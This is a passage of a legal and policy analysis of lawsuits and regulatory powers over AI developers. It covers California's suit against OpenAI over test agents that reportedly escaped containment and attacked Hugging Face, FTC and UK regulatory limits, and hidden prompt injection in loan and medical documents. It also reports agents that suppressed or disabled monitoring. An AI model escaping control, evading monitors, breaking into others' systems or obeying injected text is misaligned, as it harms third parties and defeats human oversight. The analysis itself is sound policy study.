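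The two sides are also in dispute over that information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by sending mostly public material and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools than a subpoena, since he can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, but it also commits him to a case before he knows its full extent. According to the Associated Press, Bonta writes that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the true extent of the violations and of the future risk unknown.

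OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement to CNBC that the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. The spokesperson also complained that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found.

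The point about other laboratories is a weak defence to the deception claim, because a false assurance does not become true when competitors have the same problem. It may help OpenAI more in arguing that its precautions were reasonable, provided that competitors took similar ones. But it could also hurt the company, because if every major laboratory knew that agents escape, OpenAI presumably knew it too.

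### Why a nuisance claim can cover people who are not customers

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads and polluted rivers. The law protects rights that people share as members of a community, so the victims need not have bought anything from the defendant. California defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything injurious to health or anything that obstructs the free use of property. The nuisance is public if it affects an entire community or "any considerable number of persons".

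This fits the Hugging Face attack better than a test based on consumer injury does. Bonta argues that everyone online is at risk, which would be a considerable number of people, and that they should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. If a court agrees, it does not matter whether Hugging Face is a consumer.

Nuisance law can also deal with future harm. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard to prevent further injury. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017) a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to pay towards finding and removing the paint before it poisoned more children. They eventually settled for $305 million.

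California still has several things to prove:

- OpenAI's testing must interfere with a right that the public holds in common. OpenAI can say that a break-in at one company violates that company's private rights, and that even a hundred such break-ins do not add up to a public right.
- The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, so a court will weigh the seriousness of the danger against the usefulness of the testing.
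- OpenAI's conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the hazard.
- There must be something left to abate.

Causation is probably the easiest of these. In 2021 a California judge ruled for several opioid manufacturers in a nuisance case, largely because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. In that case, doctors and patients stood between the companies and the harm, whereas OpenAI ran the agents itself.

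The last requirement could be harder to meet because OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards. A judge might decide that a hazard from July no longer existed by the time of trial. Bonta has some evidence that the danger continues. According to the Associated Press, he alleges that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

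Courts have good reason to be cautious about this use of nuisance law. Almost any risky industry affects a considerable number of people, and a judge who decides how an AI laboratory should contain its models is doing a job that legislators normally give to an expert regulator. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly for these reasons. California's courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims, but they have not had to apply the doctrine to software that a company was testing in private.

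### What the penalties could amount to

Bonta wants an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. According to the Associated Press, he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. Smalley puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation against each defendant found responsible. Under the statute this is the maximum, and a judge may set a lower amount based on factors such as how serious and persistent the conduct was and how much the defendant can pay.

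Restitution may be small. In California it normally means returning money or property that the defendant obtained from the victim. OpenAI took no payment from Hugging Face through the attack, so Hugging Face would have difficulty recovering its clean-up costs as restitution. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false assurance would have a better claim to recover some of what they paid.

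The penalties depend mostly on how the court counts violations, which the statute does not explain. The following calculation uses the $2,500 maximum and assumes that both named defendants are liable.

| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Against one defendant | Against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
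| Each agent that took part in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading assurance | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The figure of one million readers is hypothetical, but California courts have often counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading message, or by the number of copies. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a trial court counted 275,195 violations by Johnson & Johnson and imposed $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in some of the conversations the trial court had counted.

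California therefore has a strong financial reason to concentrate on what OpenAI told people. If the court counted only escapes, the maximum penalty for 80 escapes would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company worth more than $850 billion. False statements that reached a large audience could cost it billions. The penalty would then depend little on how dangerous the testing was. A laboratory that lost control of 80 agents but had made no promises would owe far less than one that broke a widely read promise once.

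The injunction probably matters more for the safety of future tests. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test environments, monitor them and report escapes, and could hold the company in contempt of court if it disobeyed.

### Florida's suit over a product on the market

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses legal tools similar to California's, relying on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and public nuisance. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The facts, however, concern a product with millions of users in Florida.

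The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task, including managing people's healthcare, without disclosing that it can be wrong. The state contrasts this marketing with a long list of alleged harms, including that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, assisted mass shooters, and made children dependent on a tool that imitates compassion while collecting their data.

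Each part of the Section 5 tests has an obvious counterpart here. Parents read the company's advertisements before deciding what their children could use. The alleged injuries include deaths. Children cannot easily avoid a danger when the company has told their parents that it does not exist. Under Florida's statute, courts must also give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so federal precedents are useful to the state.

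Florida's main difficulty will be proving causation. OpenAI can argue that a person in crisis had many influences, or that a gunman would have acted anyway. For California, there is no serious doubt about whose agents attacked Hugging Face, but it is far from clear that consumer law protects the company.

The division between released products and internal testing is already becoming less clear. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated state suits filed on 14 October by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Like Florida's suit, they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about product safety, but they also cite the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Iowa had been pressing the company since August, when it and 14 other states demanded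 answers about the attack (1430 KASI, *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI*, 2026).

### Dangers that a company has kept to itself

Consumer law is strongest against false assurances and injuries that have already happened. It is weaker against a laboratory that discovers its prototype can escape, says nothing and carries on, because the laboratory has not lied to customers or hurt anyone outside the company.

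The FTC dealt with a similar silence in *International Harvester* (1984). The company made tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver if someone opened the fuel cap, and for years it did not warn farmers adequately. The Commission held that the silence was not deceptive, because it did not make anything the company had said misleading. But it found the silence unfair, because farmers had suffered serious burns that a cheap warning could have prevented. The unfairness finding depended on injuries to customers, which an unreleased model cannot have caused.

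The unfairness test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can act before an injury occurs. But the agency would need evidence that substantial harm to consumers was probable, and experts may disagree about how likely that harm is with a new kind of model. California's law is more flexible, since a court may forbid an unfair practice that a company only "proposes to engage in", and a nuisance case can target a hazard before it injures anyone else.

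A private suit filed on 12 November 2026 will test how far consumer protection law reaches. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit organisations ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies are building systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control. Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, including a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and a passage in Anthropic's stock market filing on whether the insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

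Those warnings make a deception case harder, because a company that publicly predicts disaster has not hidden the general danger. The plaintiffs use them to show that the companies know the risk and continue anyway. Unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, because they are private parties. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent staff time responding to the practice it challenges, so the nonprofits may qualify. They would then have to persuade a judge to restrain five of the largest AI developers based mainly on predictions.

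Voluntary promises could give the FTC more grounds for enforcement. Zheng reports that on 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed safety commitments, promising internal controls, independent outside assessments and measures to prevent unauthorised access to other people's systems. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as a deceptive practice, and it could treat a broken safety commitment the same way if the promise was specific and mattered to customers. Companies that foresee this may make vaguer promises in future or stop making them.

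Regulators would also have to find out about the danger. Section 5 does not generally require companies to report near misses, and an agency needs some reason to begin asking questions. Bonta announced his formal investigation the month after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the admission of more than 80 losses of control came later. If the agents had escaped in July without breaking into anyone else's systems, he might never have opened an investigation.

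## Legal limits on American agencies that rely on old statutes

Suppose the FTC finds that a developer is training a model it cannot reliably contain, and orders the company to stop until it proves its containment is adequate. Congress gave the agency its power over unfair and deceptive practices in 1938, and Section 5 contains nothing about AI. The company would almost certainly fight the order in court.

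To halt a training run, the FTC has to bring a case. It can do so before its own administrative judge, after which the commissioners may issue a cease-and-desist order and the company may ask a federal appeals court to set it aside. That can take years. The FTC can also ask a federal district court for an injunction, which is faster but leaves the decision to a judge. Either way, the courts have final authority, and since 2018 they have become less willing to let agencies draw new powers from old statutes.

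### The best precedent for the FTC

Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency sued Wyndham, arguing that its poor security was an unfair practice. Wyndham replied that Congress had passed separate data security laws for fields such as credit reporting and children's websites, which would have been unnecessary if Section 5 already covered the subject.

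In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that unfairness law can cover data security without a specific statute, and that narrower laws on data security did not take this power away from the FTC. Wyndham also argued that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed. The court answered that a company need only have fair notice that a judge could read the unfairness law to cover its conduct. Wyndham settled before trial, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

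Containing a model is similar to securing customer data, since a company could find and fix weaknesses in both before anyone gets hurt. But Wyndham's own customers had their card details stolen, which made the injury to consumers easy to see. The FTC also wanted Wyndham to improve its security, but never asked it to close its hotels in the meantime.

### Who decides what Section 5 means

For 40 years, under a 1984 ruling called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they must respect discretion Congress has clearly given it, but they may no longer defer to an agency just because a statute is ambiguous.

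A judge would therefore decide, without deferring to the FTC, whether a company that the developer's AI agents might hack counts as an injured consumer. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that courts owe some deference to the FTC's judgement that a practice is unfair, but it is unclear how much of that deference remains.

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings. Under the FTC Act, the commissioners' findings of fact are conclusive if evidence supports them. How likely a model is to escape is largely a question of fact, so courts would give the FTC's view of it substantial weight. This deference applies only to orders the commissioners issue themselves. If the FTC sues in district court to save time, the judge finds the facts.

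### The major questions doctrine

The company could also argue that Congress never gave the FTC a power of this size. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a general phrase.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act did not authorise limits based on such a shift. It reasoned that the agency had found a sweeping power in a little-used provision, that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar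 schemes, and that planning the nation's energy mix was outside the agency's usual expertise.

The major questions doctrine came up again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law did not authorise tariffs, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

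The law firm analysis *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the majority as sharply divided over the role of the major questions doctrine. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the ruling.

That seems overstated for an agency such as the FTC. The Court did not overrule or narrow *West Virginia*. The three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, would have upheld the tariffs, but all three had joined the *West Virginia* majority, so there were probably still six votes for applying the doctrine to a domestic regulator. The justices who did not rely on the doctrine also refused to find a large power in a general word, and the FTC would be asking a court to find one.

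The order to stop training has several features that troubled the Court in these cases. Roberts pointed out that no president had used the 1977 law to impose tariffs in its half century, and the FTC appears never to have halted research on an unreleased product. Frontier models also attract enormous investment. The company could also cite a January 2022 ruling in which the Court blocked a federal rule requiring about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take regular tests. The workplace safety agency behind that rule had authority over dangers at work, and the Court would not let it regulate a risk that people face everywhere. An escaped model might similarly threaten everyone online, while the FTC's authority over unfair practices covers injury to consumers.

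The FTC would reply that it was dealing with one company's conduct, not regulating an industry. In *SEC v. Terraform Labs* (2023), a federal judge in New York rejected a major questions defence after the SEC applied securities laws from the 1930s to crypto tokens. But he did so partly because he thought the crypto industry was not important enough to the economy for the doctrine to apply, and a developer of frontier models could easily argue that its own industry is.

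The result would probably depend on how the FTC framed the order. An order requiring one laboratory to fix defects that the agency had proved would look like ordinary enforcement in the tradition of *Wyndham*. But if the laboratory needed the FTC's approval for further training, the order would look like a licence, and a court would expect Congress to create a licensing scheme expressly.

### Why "adequate" is the weakest word in the order

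LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. File-sharing software on a billing manager's computer exposed a file with personal information about some 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that the poor security had been unfair but threw out the order because it did not require the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to choose between competing experts on what was reasonable, and would end up managing the company's computer security.

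This objection applies to only part of the order to the AI developer. A company would understand an instruction to stop training a model, but not what containment would be adequate to end the ban. Experts on AI safety would disagree about that at least as much as experts on data security would about their own field. A court could strike out the containment condition alone, but the ban would then be permanent, which would be hard to justify because an FTC remedy must bear a reasonable relation to the violation.

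The order is most likely to fail on this point, although the FTC could avoid the problem by redrafting the order. *LabMD* binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the FTC Act lets a company challenge a cease-and-desist order in any circuit where it does business. A developer with customers in Atlanta could therefore choose the court that decided *LabMD*. Seeking a district court injunction instead would not avoid the problem, because federal rules require injunctions to describe in reasonable detail what they forbid or require.

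After *LabMD*, the FTC began to write more detailed data security orders, with specific safeguards and outside assessments. It could do the same for containment. An order might require the developer to remove any network route from the test environment to the internet, keep working passwords out of that environment, run monitoring that the agents cannot switch off, and have an outside assessor try to break out. Training could resume once the company had complied. Such an order would be much less vague. It would also look less like a licence, because the company would not have to persuade the FTC of anything as open-ended as adequacy.

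The FTC has obtained drastic remedies involving AI. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance in its shops. Both cases were settled, so no court tested whether the FTC could have imposed the same terms on a company that contested them.

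Careful drafting does not make up for a lack of evidence. Unless the developer's agents have already broken into other companies' systems, a judge may well decide that the agency has not shown that substantial injury to consumers is likely, before considering any of the other doctrines.

### What the FTC could collect

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) would not stop the order, because that case concerned monetary relief. Scott Tucker's payday loan businesses had misled borrowers about what they would have to repay, and a district court ordered $1.27 billion in restitution and repayment of profits. The FTC had relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction is a way to stop ongoing or future conduct and that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments.

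The FTC can still recover money for consumers under another section, but usually only after it proves a violation of one of its rules, or completes an administrative case and then shows a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though California's Unfair Competition Law does allow penalties for a first violation.

The FTC can seek penalties once a company disobeys a final order. In 2025 the maximum was about $53,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored the order for a year would owe at most about $19 million if the court counted one violation a day, which a large AI company might regard as a modest cost of training. The FTC would have to ask a court for an injunction enforcing the order, so that further disobedience could put the company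 in contempt.

### The president's control over the commissioners

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

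According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the limits on removing FTC commissioners. On the same day, it let governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history. The dissenters thought this exception was hard to reconcile with the general rule.

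*Slaughter* leaves the FTC's powers over companies unchanged, so it could still order a developer to stop training a model on the same legal basis as before. But a president who considered the model important to national strategy could dismiss the commissioners who voted for the order, or threaten to. A president hostile to a developer could also replace commissioners who declined to pursue it. European data protection authorities are legally protected from this kind of pressure, and Congress can probably no longer give the FTC the same protection.

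According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority for certain decisions, or by taking back some of the FTC's powers. Justice Gorsuch suggested in a separate opinion that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers had it known the president would control them. He also thought a president would probably veto any attempt to reduce those powers.

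### The proposed policy statement on accuracy

The president was already directing the FTC before *Slaughter*. An executive order of December 2025 gave the agency until 11 March 2026 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) announced a proposal, approved by two votes to none, on 1 July, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling. Chairman Ferguson said it advanced the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

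Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory of deception. The theory is that AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give users the most accurate and useful answer possible, and that consumers reasonably expect this. A company therefore deceives consumers if it secretly steers its model towards some other goal, such as an ideological one. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what it sees as historical injustices.

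Ordinary mistakes do not count as steering, although a company could deceive people about how often its model makes them. A company can avoid liability by disclosing what its model is optimized for, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough if the marketing creates a different impression.

The FTC's theory could affect some safety measures. A developer might train a model to give deliberately poor answers about growing dangerous viruses, without telling the user that it is holding back. That looks like undisclosed steering under the theory, unless the company has clearly told users about it. An open refusal would be legally safer, as would a prominent notice that the model limits its help on dangerous subjects.

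The most basic objection is that the FTC would be regulating speech. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, argues that the agency has authority over commercial speech, such as advertising, but that most chatbot answers are not commercial. In 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. Encyclopedias have also long promised accuracy and impartiality, but according to the comments, the FTC never policed the content of their articles on that basis.

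The FTC would probably answer that it is targeting false marketing, not the chatbot's answers. Szóka and colleagues reply that the agency cannot judge a claim of objectivity without judging what is objective. They are right about many political questions. But a company may also make a claim about its own conduct, such as that it has not trained its model to favour one party. If internal instructions show that it did, the FTC can prove the claim false without deciding which party is right.

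They also consider most of the companies' statements too vague to be deceptive. The FTC quotes OpenAI's remark that it is working hard to make AI "more useful and reliable" and a description of Grok as "truth-seeking", but nobody can measure either claim. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre, adds that the major developers tell users plainly that answers may be wrong. This is a good defence against a complaint about errors but a weaker one against a complaint about steering, because users who are told that a model makes mistakes have not been told that its developer caused some of them deliberately.

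The evidence about what consumers expect is thin. The FTC relied on an Anthropic report that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, and concluded that people overwhelmingly trust the system to pursue their objectives. Szóka and colleagues point out that people may not check because they are busy or care little about the answer. A survey asking users what they believe about steering would be more useful.

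They also object to requiring companies to label their own products as biased, which they regard as compelled speech. The Supreme Court allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures about products, and political bias in AI is plainly controversial. A notice about safety limits on virus research would be easier to defend.

The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on 7 July, with comments due by 31 July. The register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Adopting the statement would not settle the dispute. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. After *Loper Bright*, a court also would not have to accept the FTC's reading of Section 5.

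### Whether the FTC can displace state AI laws

The proposal's most contested claim is that Section 5 preempts, or overrides, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. The FTC accepts that its act does not expressly preempt state laws, but argues that such a law conflicts with Section 5. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state has since revised. The FTC fears that developers will distort their models' outputs to avoid liability when customers use the models in ways that disadvantage a protected group.

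Colorado could dispute what counts as distortion. A hiring model trained on past decisions may accurately predict whom an employer would have hired but not who would do the job well. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, expected Colorado to argue that its law prevents models from repeating biases in the data.

Federal law can preempt state law by implication if it occupies a whole field or if the two conflict. ICLE would welcome a uniform national policy, but it thinks the FTC Act meets neither condition. The Act does not occupy the field, because states have enforced their own consumer laws alongside it for decades. ICLE also sees no conflict, because it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5 as well.

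The FTC's own proposal supports that conclusion. If a developer can adjust its model for Colorado and avoid deception by telling users about the change, it can obey both laws. Arnold & Porter raises the possibility that the FTC might still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully. But courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in traditional state fields such as consumer protection, and a general purpose of preventing deception is weak evidence that Congress meant to.

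*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues on constitutional grounds that only Congress can displace the states' AI laws. It says that Congress considered a moratorium on such laws in 2025 and did not pass one, and that the FTC cannot achieve the same result with a policy statement. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court similarly gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement, in the preamble to a regulation, that its labelling rules preempted state claims.

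EPIC also contends that complying with a state AI law cannot be deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate. This goes too far, since a company could comply with Colorado's law and still lie to its customers about how it had changed the model. But the deception would be the false statement, which would give the FTC no reason to set aside the state law.

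A binding federal rule would be a firmer basis for preempting state law than a policy statement. Jung explains that the FTC would have to publish an advance notice and a proposed rule, take comments on both, analyse the rule's effects and probably hold hearings on disputed facts. It would also have to show that the deceptive practice is prevalent. He expects this to take several years. The FTC would still have to identify actual state laws that force companies to deceive people, and as of February 2026 he knew of none in effect.

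Until a court rules on the theory, a developer could face a state penalty if it doesn't change its model and an FTC investigation if it does. EPIC worries that this threat will discourage companies from following state law even if the FTC would lose in court. The theory would be hard to apply to California's SB 53, because that law requires frontier developers to be open about safety, not to change what their models tell users.

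## Sector regulators and models that belong to no sector

American officials are trying to apply one consumer statute to AI laboratories. Britain and Australia have mostly left AI to the regulators that already supervise banks, hospitals, transport and communications. Each regulator applies its usual rules to any firm in its field that uses AI. Under this approach, regulation by use, regulators look at what a firm does to its customers or patients and pay little attention to where its software came from.

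Sector regulation works well when the technology belongs to one field. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company that wants to put self-driving cars on the road to get authorisation and take legal responsibility for how the cars drive. The transport authorities can therefore deal directly with the developer. A general-purpose model belongs to no single field, so no authority has the same relationship with the company that trains it.

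### One model and three customers

Suppose an American developer licenses the same model to three customers in Britain. A bank uses it to assess loan applications. A software company builds it into a tool that listens to hospital consultations and writes a summary for the patient's record. A messaging app offers it as an assistant that people can use in group chats.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how the bank treats its customers, and the Bank of England supervises its financial soundness. They can demand the bank's records, hold a senior manager responsible for failures, and fine the bank or restrict its business. But a bank can tell them only what it knows about a model it has bought. In a survey the two regulators published in 2024, a third of the AI uses financial firms reported came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they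 used.

In the hospital, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the tool if it counts as a medical device. The agency said in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model adapted for a medical purpose probably is. The software company, rather than the model's developer, therefore has to produce the safety evidence and report serious incidents. The Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital.

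Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees the messaging app under the Online Safety Act 2023. The app's provider must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including content the assistant produces in a group chat, and must remove such content once it knows about it.

Suppose the model has a flaw that makes it obey instructions a stranger has hidden in the text it reads. A loan applicant hides a line in a payslip telling the model to approve the loan. Text in a referral letter makes the hospital tool leave an allergy out of a patient's record, and a message in a group chat makes the assistant post an illegal image. Each regulator can order its own firm to add checks or stop using the model. None can order the developer to retrain the model, and each may take a while to learn that the others have the same problem.

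Financial regulators have the most promising way around this. Since 2023 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The regulators can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it. The Treasury had designated no one by January 2026, when the Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI and urged them to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Designation would still cover only the services a developer supplies to financial firms, so the regulators could examine whether a bank's model will keep working but would have little basis for examining whether the developer's next model can design a virus.

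British privacy and consumer law apply directly to a developer that sells a chatbot to the public. But *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that the laws relevant to AI apply mainly at deployment and leave responsibility with users of AI rather than its designers. It adds that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. That is accurate for general-purpose models, but not for medical devices and self-driving cars, which need approval before sale or use.

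### Five principles and no new powers

Britain chose this arrangement deliberately. In a white paper of March 2023, the Conservative government of the time asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision.

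The principles had no legal force, and the regulators got no new powers to apply them. The government said it might later require regulators by law to take the principles into account, but it never did. Regulators could therefore act only where they already had a relevant power. For example, a regulator with a power over unfair lending could use it against an unfair lending model.

In February 2024 the same government conceded that the most capable general-purpose models strained this approach and that their developers might eventually need binding requirements. Labour won the election that July and used the King's Speech to promise legislation for companies developing the most powerful models (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). More than two years later, no bill had followed.

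Coordination between regulators is also voluntary. The FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the Competition and Markets Authority work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. They share research and plan joint work, and in 2024 they began a pilot service that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving more than one regulator. The forum could help Ofcom and the FCA notice that the bank and the messaging app use the same faulty model. But the MHRA is not a member, and the forum cannot issue orders itself because it has only its members' existing powers to draw on.

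### A testing body that companies can refuse

The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, knows more about frontier models than any other British body. It tests models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It belongs to no sector and examines the model itself, so it does much of what the sector regulators cannot.

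However, it depends on the developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, points out that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

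The institute has reasons to be wary of becoming a regulator. Companies may show more to a body that cannot fine them, and the institute needs good relations with laboratories that are mostly abroad. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. But the same companies decide how much it sees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, gave the prime minister the example of Anthropic, which had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026).

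### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines, and passed it less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. The Act never mentions chatbots as a category. According to guidance that Ofcom has given since November 2024, a chatbot falls under the Act if it does any of the following:

- lets users share what it produces with other users;
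- searches several websites or databases to answer a question;
- can generate pornographic material, in which case its provider must check users' ages.

A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography is outside the Act. Most of the largest chatbots now search the web, so the Act probably covers at least part of what they do. These criteria have little to do with danger. A harmless recipe assistant could fall under the Act because it searches the web, while a chatbot that gives a lonely teenager harmful advice from what it learned in training could remain outside it.

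Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how much depends on these details. Around the start of 2026, people used it to create sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Grok was available inside X, Musk's social network, and as a separate app and website. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January, and Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act clearly applied to X because people could post the images there.

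Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because of how the Act deals with chatbots. It looked instead at whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Ofcom's power therefore depended on where the user had typed the request, even if the model and the victims were the same. The Information Commissioner had less difficulty, because making an intimate image of a real person uses that person's data. In February the office opened its own investigation of both X and xAI.

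The government responded that month by promising to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would close the gap the Grok case exposed, though the duties would still concern what a service shows its users.

Ofcom was still reporting on the Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. The same update (Ofcom, 2026) covers X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. X had become faster, but *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed illegal material. Checking a platform's moderation is familiar work for Ofcom, which seems to do it persistently, but it does not involve examining a model.

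### Fields with weak regulators, or none

Some fields have no strong regulator to apply the five principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, examined the white paper's plan in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) and found that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. No regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, even in regulated sectors. Schools and police forces answer to an uneven group of bodies. Much of what central government does, such as detecting benefit fraud, is not directly regulated, and shops have no sector regulator.

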